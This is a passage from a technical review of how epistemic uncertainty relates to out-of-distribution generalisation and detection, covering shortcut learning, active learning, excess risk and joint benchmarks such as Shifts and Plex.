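An ensemble that has learned only the colour rule has the same problem as the one that learned only jackets. Its measured epistemic uncertainty on blue circles is zero, but all its answers on them are wrong. The case for joint study therefore depends on the trained models differing where the data don't determine the rule.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which of several predictive cues a network learns to use. They used DSprites, a set of simple shapes on a black background, to build diagonal datasets, in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label equally well. They trained three kinds of network on three classes, with ten random initialisations each, then tested them on images that mixed the cues freely. All three kinds almost always classified by colour, and the initialisation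 made little difference. For two of them, a plain feedforward network and a vision transformer, accuracy at naming the shape was 33.3%, so they were right only when shape and colour happened to indicate the same class.

"Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?" argues that networks prefer simple cues because far more settings of the weights implement a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is much more likely to end at a simple cue. The preference was weaker on photographs of faces than on DSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. On faces, networks tended to use ethnicity before gender and age, but no cue dominated completely, so the members of an ensemble would probably disagree more than on DSprites.

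Language models can fail in a similar way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, repeatedly gave the same programming tasks to three models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. One task asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a list of mixed types. The task's author wanted the largest integer, but the description doesn't say so, and the models consistently returned the largest number of any kind. Such consistent misreadings affected about 11% of the tasks in MBPP, a standard set of programming problems, and over half in versions that the test-makers had deliberately made vaguer. Here the ambiguity is in the instructions rather than the training data, and the samples come from one model at a time. But anyone who relied on disagreement between answers would have had no warning.

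A supporter of joint study can reply that these ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty badly. The shape rule still fits the training data, so the uncertainty is real even if no network in the ensemble represents it. The remedy is to train models to differ, which Mucsányi and colleagues expect to increase disagreement on unseen combinations. Shamsi and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1 to 4 points from training models to differ during adaptation. *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models from the same pretraining run agreed with each other much more than models from different runs, which suggests that differences may have to start as early as pretraining.

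This reply is reasonable, but it leaves two problems. Networks can differ in countless ways that don't matter to the user, so somebody has to choose which differences to encourage. And if some members of an ensemble classify by colour and others by shape, their disagreement shows only that the classification of blue circles is uncertain. Finding out which rule is right requires a labelled blue circle.

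### Active learning as the practical link

Active learning is one way to get such labels. A model trains on a small labelled set, then scores its uncertainty on a large pool of unlabelled inputs. The most uncertain inputs are labelled, the model trains again with the new labels, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. If the common-cause argument is right, this should improve OOD accuracy faster than labelling inputs at random.

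Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested this on several datasets. In Waterbirds, a model has to tell land birds from water birds in pictures that combine a bird with a separate background. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, which makes it a spurious cue. At each step the model requested labels for the images x with the highest score

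a(x) = −max p(y | x)

where the maximum is over the labels y. These are the images for which its most likely label had the lowest probability.

On a test set where half the backgrounds did not match, a pretrained network that chose its own training images averaged 11 points higher in accuracy than one trained on random images. On the mismatched images alone, the gain was 25 points. The network that chose its images needed a fifth as many labels to reach the other's final accuracy. Its selections explain the gains, because it chose mismatched images far more often than they occurred in the pool, although they were not identified as mismatched. The gains were smaller on camera-trap photographs (9 points) and on product reviews by new reviewers (1 point).

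Networks without pretraining did no better when they selected their own training images, and some did worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already represents bird type and background as separate features. A network that had not yet learned to represent the bird separately would have no basis for being more uncertain about a duck on land. Selection also depends on the pool containing mismatched images, which made up about one in twenty here.

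The score in this experiment measures predictive uncertainty, so it would also favour images that are ambiguous. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) separates epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity in a set-up where the exact epistemic uncertainty of every image is known. Selecting small ImageNet images by epistemic uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as selecting them by entropy, and reached a middling level of performance with 47.8% fewer labels. This is good evidence that the epistemic part is what makes a label useful, although in practice engineers can only estimate it.

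Those estimates can be poor where spurious cues are strong. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) reports that the usual uncertainty-based methods fail when there are spurious correlations, and proposes adding up uncertainty over whole sources of data instead of judging each input separately. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that selecting data by ensemble disagreement was no better than random selection for language reward models. This would happen if the ensemble members relied on the same shortcut, because selection by disagreement never picks the inputs on which all members are confidently wrong.

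Calibration does not necessarily help either. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) used active learning to predict properties of materials unlike those in the training data. Multiplying all the uncertainty estimates by a correction factor made them more realistic but barely affected the results, because it left the ranking of the materials unchanged.

### Epistemic uncertainty as excess risk

A different definition of epistemic uncertainty avoids the problem of shared shortcuts, at least on paper. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define it as excess risk, the part of a model's expected loss that a better model could avoid:

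excess risk of f at x = R(f, x) − R(f*, x)

Here R(f, x) is the expected loss of model f on input x, and f* is the best possible predictor, which uses the true probability of every label. The loss of f* is the aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from R(f, x) leaves the avoidable error, so under this definition a model that is badly wrong on an unambiguous input cannot have low epistemic uncertainty. If five networks all wrongly label a blue circle "B", their disagreement is zero, but with the error rate as the loss, each has an excess risk of 1, the maximum.

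Excess risk and mutual information are closely related. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) shows that a Bayesian version of excess risk equals widely used measures of epistemic uncertainty. The blue circle illustrates both the link and its limits. Suppose a learner considers only the colour and shape rules, and predicts each label with a probability equal to its belief in the matching rule. With logarithmic loss, the values in nats are:

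| Belief in the colour rule | Mutual information | Excess risk if colour is right | Excess risk if shape is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

In each row, the mutual information is the average of the two excess risks, weighted by the learner's belief in each rule. It is the avoidable loss the learner should expect if its beliefs are sound. But if shape is the right rule, the more the learner leans towards colour, the lower its measured uncertainty and the higher its actual loss. A preference for simple cues can produce this misplaced belief.

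Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) estimates excess risk by training a second model to predict the main model's errors on inputs outside its training set, then subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. To get errors on unfamiliar inputs without collecting new data, Lahlou and colleagues trained copies of the main model without some classes and recorded the copies' losses on those classes.

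"DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction" tested its method, DEUP, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD data. It measured how well each method's uncertainty ranked the inputs by the model's actual loss, where a rank correlation of 1 would be perfect. DEUP scored 0.426, against 0.381 for an ensemble and 0.287 for a less compute-intensive method that randomly switches off parts of one network. DEUP and the ensemble detected OOD inputs equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.933, so the AUROC did not reflect the difference in how well they tracked error. However, no CIFAR-10 label is right for a house number, so the loss measured how far the network was from rejecting every class. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about inputs that the network could have labelled correctly.

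DEUP would have the original problem again on a diagonal dataset. The main model makes no errors on held-out red circles and blue squares, so an error predictor trained on them has no basis for predicting errors on blue circles. Estimating the excess risk there requires labelled blue circles or a good substitute, and the main model also needs labelled blue circles to learn the right rule.

Excess risk is not always the best guide to what to label, even when it is known exactly. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared selection by true excess risk with random selection on five image datasets. Selection by excess risk ended with higher accuracy on four of them, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, but over the labelling process as a whole it did worse than random selection on four of the five. Evidently, the input on which a model could improve most is not always the one whose label helps it most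 on other inputs.

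## The case for studying them apart

At least three questions arise when a model receives an input. Which of the known labels is right? Does the input come from a different distribution than the training data? Will the model's prediction be correct? OOD generalisation concerns the first question, OOD detection the second and predictive uncertainty the third. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the choice between models, but researchers often use it to answer the second or third question as well. The case for studying these subjects apart is that an answer to one question does not settle the others, so a method that works for one may fail for another. Here is how the answers can vary for a classifier that knows only cats and dogs:

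| Input | Which known label is right? | From a different distribution? | Will the prediction be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat, like those in the training data | Cat | No | Almost certainly |
| Badly blurred photograph of a cat from the same collection | Cat | No | Perhaps half the time |
| Drawing of a cat, after training on photographs only | Cat | Yes | Depends on the rule the classifier learned |
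| Photograph of an aeroplane | Neither | Yes | No |

### The ideal score for each question

The strongest version of the argument assumes perfect knowledge. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* works out which score would be best for each task if every relevant quantity were known. For detection, it is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

where p_ood and p_id are the probability densities of OOD and in-distribution inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. This ratio depends on neither the labels nor the model. Someone who wants to catch wrong predictions needs the model's expected loss at x instead, and someone who wants to catch avoidable errors needs its excess risk. Both depend on the true label probabilities and on what the model predicts.

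The paper illustrates this by fitting a curve to noisy points. One region has a quickly oscillating true curve and little noise, another has few training points, and a third has a lot of noise. The ideal detection score flags the region with few training points, the expected loss flags the noisy region, and the excess risk flags places where the fitted curve is wrong. These scores are all exact, so better estimates could not make them agree.

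### A cat-and-dog classifier and an aeroplane

Li and colleagues argue that most OOD detectors fail because they answer the wrong question. Their paper, *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, appeared at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It specifically criticises detectors that start from a classifier trained only on familiar classes and rely on either its confidence or its features, the internal numbers from which it computes label probabilities.

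A cat-and-dog classifier learns features that distinguish cats from dogs, but its training doesn't require it to learn features that distinguish both from aeroplanes. If an aeroplane has a feature that the classifier associates with cats, the classifier may confidently label it a cat.

Detectors based on confidence treat uncertainty about which known label is right as if it were uncertainty about where the input came from. As a result, they can mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, and the reverse. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, like the cluttered desk, and networks are more uncertain about these than about other familiar images. When Li and colleagues tested whether confidence could separate such photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong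 to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images.

They also tested 14 networks on three collections of OOD images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a detector using the highest label probability accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. Larger networks did better but still missed many. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of unknown classes from the larger version of ImageNet, the detector wrongly accepted 83% of images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest network, which had been pretrained on web-scale data. Higher accuracy on familiar images does not guarantee better detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks using 21 detection methods and found that average detection performance rose and then fell as accuracy increased.

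### What the features contain

Other detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the features of x, μ_c is the average features of class c, and Σ is the covariance of the features. Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the features normally vary a lot.

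Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since a network can distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks by fur or legs, which dogs also have.

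A better distance measure might have detected the dogs, so the team also tested how much information the features contain. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell ImageNet images from OOD images using their features. A real detector could not train on the OOD data. They did this for four ImageNet networks and three OOD collections. On held-out images, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder collections from ImageNet. In a later comparison, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still below 0.95 for the largest network.

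The oracle also showed that detectors leave useful information unused. When the team used the OOD images to keep only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on the others, so engineers cannot choose them without knowing what kind of OOD data to expect.

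Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better and a network trained differently would have other features. Some poor scores also come from benchmark errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used benchmark included a class from the training data among its supposedly unknown classes. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still reports a similar gap between an oracle and practical detectors on other data.

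Newer evidence also suggests that the problem with the dogs is common. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) used eight benchmarks, each with training images from a single domain. A detector using Mahalanobis distances computed from a teacher network missed about 1% of images from other domains, but 81% of images of unknown classes from the training domain. The paper describes detecting such classes as largely unsolved.

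### The argument from a narrowing posterior

Many researchers have suggested that epistemic uncertainty is the principled basis for OOD detection, because it should increase away from the training data. Li and colleagues reply with an argument about what happens as the training set grows:

1. Epistemic uncertainty, as measured by mutual information, comes from the spread of the posterior over models.
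2. More in-distribution data narrow the posterior. With unlimited data it collapses onto one model, and the mutual information is then zero for every input.
3. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was in-distribution, no OOD inputs would exist at this point.
4. OOD inputs do still exist, because photographs of cats and dogs do not make aeroplanes part of the training distribution. Epistemic uncertainty and being OOD are therefore different quantities.

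Suppose, using the numbers from the office example, that two equally plausible models give an aeroplane a "cat" probability of 0.9 and 0.1. The mutual information is 0.368 nats. If more photographs of cats and dogs raise the belief in the first model to 99%, the mutual information falls to 0.017 nats. The aeroplane is still just as unlike the training data, but its averaged "cat" probability is now 0.89.

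In the accompanying experiment, the team froze the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained a new final layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the posterior over this layer's weights using the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until performance was close to that of a single network with the most probable weights.

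The experiment tests the argument only indirectly, because the detector used the highest probability in the averaged prediction, which reflects aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty. Its performance also approached that of an ordinary network, so the result shows that averaging over models stopped helping, not that it did harm.

A more serious objection concerns step 2. With a linear layer on fixed features, a large and varied training set can determine every weight, and therefore the prediction for every input. This need not hold for more flexible models. A million red circles and blue squares would leave the colour and shape rules equally plausible, and the epistemic uncertainty on a blue circle would stay at ln 2. Mucsányi and colleagues describe this gap for regions the sampling never covers.

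So the posterior does not have to collapse, and epistemic uncertainty may remain useful for detecting some OOD inputs no matter how much data there is. But step 4 needs only one kind of model in which the two quantities differ, and the linear layer is one. The argument therefore shows that they are not identical. How closely they are related in a given system is a separate, empirical question.

### The meaning of "out-of-distribution"

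Building a detector also requires defining what it should detect. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise the standard definition, under which any difference in distribution makes data OOD. They warn that researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have done so only in limited cases. They distinguish four types (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and provide a template for stating which shifts a study considers.

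Li and colleagues use an example to show how much depends on the definition of "out-of-distribution". Suppose a training set is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign a typical dog one hundredth the probability of a typical cat. This helps someone looking for unusual breeds, but not someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats, because every dog would look more suspicious than every cat.

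Learning the density of the training data and flagging improbable inputs isn't enough for the best OOD detection. Li and colleagues show this with an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of OOD to familiar inputs is e^(2x − 2), which increases with x, so the best detector flags large values and reaches an AUROC of 0.921. A detector that knows the density of familiar inputs exactly, but nothing about the OOD inputs, reaches 0.855 because it also flags very negative values, which are improbable but almost always familiar.

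The most direct alternative is to train a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Studying detection separately makes the goal clearer, but researchers still don't know what OOD inputs will look like.

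### OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty

Researchers still use OOD detection to grade estimates of epistemic uncertainty. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a software library that implements many uncertainty methods, and use it to compare the methods on common tasks. They write that OOD detection most commonly serves as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, because an input from a distribution absent from the model's training data is a typical case of ignorance.

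The test uses ResNet-50 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. Each method computes the epistemic uncertainty of familiar and OOD images and is scored by AUROC, averaged over three runs. The benchmark has separate results for near-OOD images, from SSB-hard and NINCO, and far-OOD images, from iNaturalist and a collection of textures.

On the far-OOD images, ensembles and CreRL, a method that represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, were among the methods that clearly beat a single ordinary network. Evidential methods, which train one network to output its own uncertainty about the label probabilities, were among the worst. The ranking changed with the task. When the networks could abstain on the inputs they were most uncertain about, the single network was highly competitive. In active learning on two tabular datasets, selecting examples by total uncertainty consistently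 worked better than selecting them by epistemic uncertainty.

Even the formula for epistemic uncertainty affects the OOD detection score. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman and colleagues trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, as OOD data. The AUROC was 0.860 with mutual information, 0.852 with a measure based on squared error and 0.762 with one based on the error rate. For active learning, however, the error-rate measure worked best. They cite the criticism by Li and colleagues and concede that AUROC depends on both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test.

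*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* used fourteen methods from the probly library to check whether good detectors are also good at finding avoidable errors. This check requires the true label probabilities, which the paper approximated with CIFAR-10H, a dataset with about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. It ranked the methods on each task and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

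| Rankings compared on CIFAR-10H | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Excess risk, two training runs | 0.93 |
| Excess risk and near-OOD detection | 0.18 |
| Excess risk and far-OOD detection | 0.04 |
| Excess risk and declining to answer | 0.96 |

The first row suggests that the low agreement with detection is unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement was higher elsewhere, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47 on a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, and a median of 0.21 across a group of smaller image datasets. All of these experiments measured excess risk on ordinary test images. They show that a method's detection AUROC is a poor guide to how well it finds avoidable errors on familiar data, but they didn't test how well it would find them on shifted data.

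The high correlation in the last row limits the case for studying the two topics apart. On CIFAR-10H, the inputs with the highest expected loss were nearly always those with the highest excess risk, so a method good at finding one kind was good at finding the other, even though the two tasks differ in principle.

Safety monitors are used to detect errors in a deployed model's predictions. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) found that very good OOD detection can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the one that catches errors best.

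### Why the criticism affects detection more than generalisation

Li and colleagues write mainly about detection, but they ask researchers to choose deliberately between detection and generalisation, partly because training a network to be uncertain on outliers can lower its accuracy under covariate shift. They also point out that many users would rather have a model handle images from a new hospital than flag them, and that networks are deliberately designed to make predictions that are insensitive to such changes. None of this implies that generalisation and epistemic uncertainty are unrelated.

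Under covariate shift, falling epistemic uncertainty can be a good sign. If new training data narrow the posterior onto the shape rule, the epistemic uncertainty on a blue circle disappears and the prediction is correct. A detector based on epistemic uncertainty would not flag the circle as OOD, but this would not matter to a user who only wants correct labels. The danger is greater when the posterior narrows onto a wrong rule, or when no available label is right.

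This reply applies to one of Li and colleagues' examples. They tested an existing language model trained on pairs of sentences from various genres to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, confidence-based detectors also accepted at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels. If the model labels these pairs correctly, its confidence is justified, and the detectors have failed only to identify the source of the text.

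Mucsányi and colleagues had already accepted OOD detection as "only a proxy task", whose use is "justified to some extent". They also note that unknown classes do not always produce high epistemic uncertainty, since this depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Their disagreement with Li and colleagues is therefore about how useful the proxy is, and the low correlations on CIFAR-10H suggest that it should be trusted less than it usually is in benchmarks.

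The strongest argument for studying the two apart is that detection scores are evidence only of detection. A high AUROC doesn't show that a model will label shifted inputs correctly, or that its epistemic uncertainty identifies avoidable errors. The case for separating generalisation from epistemic uncertainty is much weaker when inputs have a correct label. For example, one new label for a blue circle can both correct the prediction and remove the uncertainty. An aeroplane shown to a cat-or-dog classifier has no correct label, so the classifier first needs a way to reject both classes.

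## The case for separate methods and shared tests

On the middle view, staying accurate under shift and being uncertain about likely errors are distinct abilities that may need different methods. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier may reject aeroplanes but mislabel a drawing of a cat, or label the drawing correctly but accept an aeroplane. On this view, researchers should still measure both abilities on the same model and data, because people who rely on the classifier want to know how often the whole system will be wrong, whichever ability fails.

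*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) argues for such shared tests. Researchers usually judge robustness by how much performance drops on shifted data, and uncertainty by how well it separates shifted data from familiar data. The paper calls these "two halves of a common whole", because a model may handle some shifted inputs well, in which case low uncertainty is appropriate, and may fail on rare samples from its own training distribution. It also assumes that no model can be accurate in every situation, so where a model is inaccurate, high uncertainty should trigger a safeguard, such as handing control of a car to a human driver.

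### How a joint score works

Suppose two models label the same 100 shifted images. Model A gets 90 right and model B gets 86. Each model then passes the 20 images it is least certain about to a person, who labels them all correctly. A passes on only 3 of its 10 errors, while B passes on 12 of its 14. That leaves 7 errors in A's system and 2 in B's, so the less accurate model gives the better system.

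An error-retention curve extends this comparison to every possible division of the work. It plots the error rate of model and person together against the share of cases that the model keeps. Here are some invented values for the rest of the two curves:

| Share of images the model keeps | Errors left with A | Errors left with B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 14 |
| 80% | 7 | 2 |
| 60% | 5 | 1 |
| 40% | 3 | 0 |
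| 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The joint score is the area under the curve, and lower is better. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.042 for A and 0.020 for B. If a model passed on images in random order, its errors would disappear at a steady rate and the area would be half its error rate, or 0.05 for A and 0.07 for B. A's uncertainty therefore orders the images only slightly better than chance. Either greater accuracy or a better order can reduce the area.

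Selective prediction curves are similar but count only the cases the model keeps. With 20 images passed on, A is right on 73 of the remaining 80 (91.3%) and B on 78 (97.5%).

Which model is better can depend on how many cases a person has time to check. A is better if nobody checks anything, but if the errors are spread evenly among the 20 least certain images, B overtakes A at the ninth check. Both kinds of curve use only the order of the uncertainties. If B's confidence were much too high throughout but the order stayed the same, its curve would not change, so calibration needs a separate test.

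### Uncertainty under growing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 types of distortion used in ImageNet-C, each at five intensities, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, and measured accuracy and calibration on each of the 80 combinations. They also tested models on text and online advertising data.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Rescaling a network's confidence using held-out familiar data worked well for weak distortions, but the calibration error rose considerably for strong ones. Ensembles were the most accurate under shift and the best calibrated under strong shift. Single networks with twice as many filters did not show the same benefit, so the ensembles' greater size does not explain the benefit. Most of the gain came from the first five networks,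 although ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better.

A test on handwritten digits resembles the example of models A and B. Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. They scored the methods with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

Brier score = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here K is the number of labels, pₖ is the predicted probability of label k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With two labels, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores 0.98, and one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. A method that approximates the posterior over the network's weights was the least accurate on ordinary digits, but it had by far the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. The methods' accuracies under shift were hard to tell apart, and this method's better score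 came mainly from being confidently wrong much less often.

### Weather, translation and driving

The Shifts benchmark applied joint scoring to larger tasks, using data mostly from the technology company Yandex. For weather, Malinin and colleagues trained models on tropical, dry and mild climates from September 2018 to early April 2019, and tested them partly on snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July. An ensemble of ten models predicted the type of precipitation with 68.2% accuracy in familiar conditions and 46.7% in shifted ones. For English-to-Russian translation, an ensemble's score for overlap with reference translations fell from 30.1 on news to 21.5 on Reddit posts. For driving, models trained on dry-weather scenes from Moscow had to predict the paths of vehicles in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

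In temperature forecasts, the average error understated the benefit of ensembles. Using an ensemble instead of a single model lowered the mean squared error by about 14%, but it lowered the joint score, the area under the error-retention curve, by 42%, from 2.32 to 1.34. The single models' area was almost exactly half their mean squared error of 4.67, so their uncertainty ranked the cases no better than random. In translation, an ensemble improved the area by less than 1%.

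On the driving task, the more accurate of two ensembles had the worse area under the error-retention curve. RIP-DIM had an average error of 56.7 on a likelihood-based measure, compared with 65.2 for RIP-BC. But the area under the curve was 15.2 for RIP-DIM and 10.6 for RIP-BC, whose uncertainty was better at identifying its worst predictions. This reversal depends on the error measure, because RIP-BC was already more accurate when errors were measured as distances weighted by the model's confidence. RIP-BC's uncertainty was almost useless for recognising shifted scenes, with an AUROC of 0.52, so a detection test alone would not have shown its value.

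### Testing many abilities at once

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) extended shared testing to 10 types of task on 40 datasets. The tasks included accuracy under shift, calibration, detection of unknown classes, deferral to a person and active learning. They wanted one model to do well at all of these without adjustments for each task. Their reliability score averages 139 measurements for image models and 54 for language models. Their models, also called Plex, had up to about a billion parameters and combined pretraining with an efficient form of ensembling and changes to the final layer.

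Larger models and more pretraining data raised the score. Most abilities improved together, and detection of unknown classes had a correlation of 0.99 with performance on the pretraining data. Calibration was the exception, as two measures of it did not follow pretraining performance. Because model size and pretraining affect the overall score, it is hard to credit a good score to a particular uncertainty method unless the models compared are similar in both.

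Tran and colleagues tested how well models detected diabetic eye disease in scans from a different patient population, made with different equipment. Averaged over all rejection rates, the largest Plex model was 90.4% accurate on the scans it kept, compared with 89.5% for the same network without Plex's additions. But average scores can conceal a problem that affected every model tested. Accuracy did not rise steadily as a model rejected more of its most uncertain scans. Beyond a certain point, the models were rejecting correct predictions and keeping confident mistakes. This pattern did not appear on scans from the original population.

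### Which measurements predict accuracy under shift

Engineers often have data from only one distribution and want a measurement on that data that predicts accuracy on other distributions. Different research communities had proposed calibration, resistance to deliberate attacks and accuracy on corrupted images, but had tested them under different conditions. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared these measurements on the same networks in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). They made 172 pairs from 36 image datasets, each with a training dataset and a shifted test dataset that had the same classes. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet. Even the best design mislabelled an average of 36.4% of shifted images, compared with 10.1% of images from the training distribution.

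Wenzel and colleagues found that, among measures using a single dataset, accuracy on familiar data best predicted OOD accuracy. Accuracy on corrupted or attacked images added little once they had accounted for familiar accuracy. Accuracy on other shifted datasets was a better predictor still, which is a good reason to collect real shifted data as WILDS did. The relationship between familiar and OOD accuracy varied greatly across pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. On some pairs the two rose together, while on others networks with nearly the same familiar accuracy had very different OOD accuracy. The team never found a pair on which higher familiar accuracy systematically went with lower OOD accuracy.

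Good calibration on familiar data, by contrast, did not predict OOD accuracy. Of all the measurements, calibration was also the one whose value on familiar data least predicted its value on shifted data. In a statistical analysis that looked for a few factors underlying all the measurements, calibration mostly had its own factor. Its correlation with OOD accuracy was strongly positive on camera-trap photographs and strongly negative on satellite images. The team could see this only because they had measured both accuracy and calibration on the same networks and datasets. If one group had measured accuracy on satellite images and another had measured calibration on camera-trap photographs, nobody could have told whether the difference came from the methods or the data.

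### Using two scores to decide when to answer

The retention curves so far rely on one uncertainty score to order the cases. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use two, one for whether an input is familiar and one for whether the predicted label is right. The system answers only if both scores pass their thresholds. Its performance depends on two quantities:

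precision = correctly labelled familiar inputs that it accepts / all inputs that it accepts

recall = correctly labelled familiar inputs that it accepts / all familiar inputs

The joint score, DS-F1, is the highest value of 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) over all pairs of thresholds. A second score is the share of wrong answers among accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage. Coverage is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts.

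One of their examples shows why a joint score can be useful. They trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix improved accuracy slightly and made handwritten digits easier to detect as OOD, but it made the network's confidence a less reliable guide to its errors. Ordinary training had the better joint scores. However, which method scores higher depends on the detector. On a broader collection of far-OOD images, ordinary training had a DS-F1 of 57.1 and CutMix 55.9 with the detector from the example, but with a nearest-neighbour detector CutMix was ahead by 59.8 to 58.3.

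Adding a detector helped most when the OOD images looked very different from the training data. For an ImageNet network, adding one based on Mahalanobis distance reduced the average share of wrong answers from 9.8% to 7.7% on a mixture with far-OOD images, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% with near-OOD images. Adding a detector can never worsen these joint scores, because the search for the best pair of thresholds uses the test data and includes the option of ignoring the detector.

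A fairer test chose the thresholds on one kind of OOD data and applied them to another. Using both scores gave 26.0, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for the detector alone. With the best thresholds for the new data, using both would have given 31.9, so the poorly chosen thresholds lowered the result by much more than the second score raised it.

Li, Sha and colleagues count every accepted OOD input as an error, because all their OOD images belong to unknown classes. Their score therefore combines OOD detection with error prediction and leaves out OOD generalisation. They also propose SURE+, a method trained for both detection and error prediction.

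### Brain recordings and the cost in coverage

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a classifier to tell normal from abnormal EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They then altered the test recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital. In one case they doubled the sampling rate, which made the signal look smoother than the training recordings. The patient's diagnosis stayed the same, so the shifted input still had a correct label.

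The classifier's confidence did worse than chance at detecting this change, with an AUROC of 0.383. SITN, a detector based on a separate model of how the system represents normal input, reached 0.989. But on unaltered recordings, confidence was much better than SITN at predicting which answers were wrong. Bomatter and Gouk therefore combined the two, so that the system answered only when SITN classed the recording as normal and the estimated chance of being right was at least 60%. They set SITN's threshold without OOD data by accepting a false-alarm rate of 1%.

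| What the system rejects | Share answered, unaltered only | Accuracy | Share answered, half altered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Unfamiliar recordings | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Uncertain predictions | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

On the mixed data, the combination raised accuracy from 67.5% to 84.1% on the cases the system answered, but it answered only about 44 of every 100. Per 100 cases, wrong answers fell from about 32 to 7 and correct answers fell from about 68 to 37. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and whether a specialist has time for the 56 unanswered cases.

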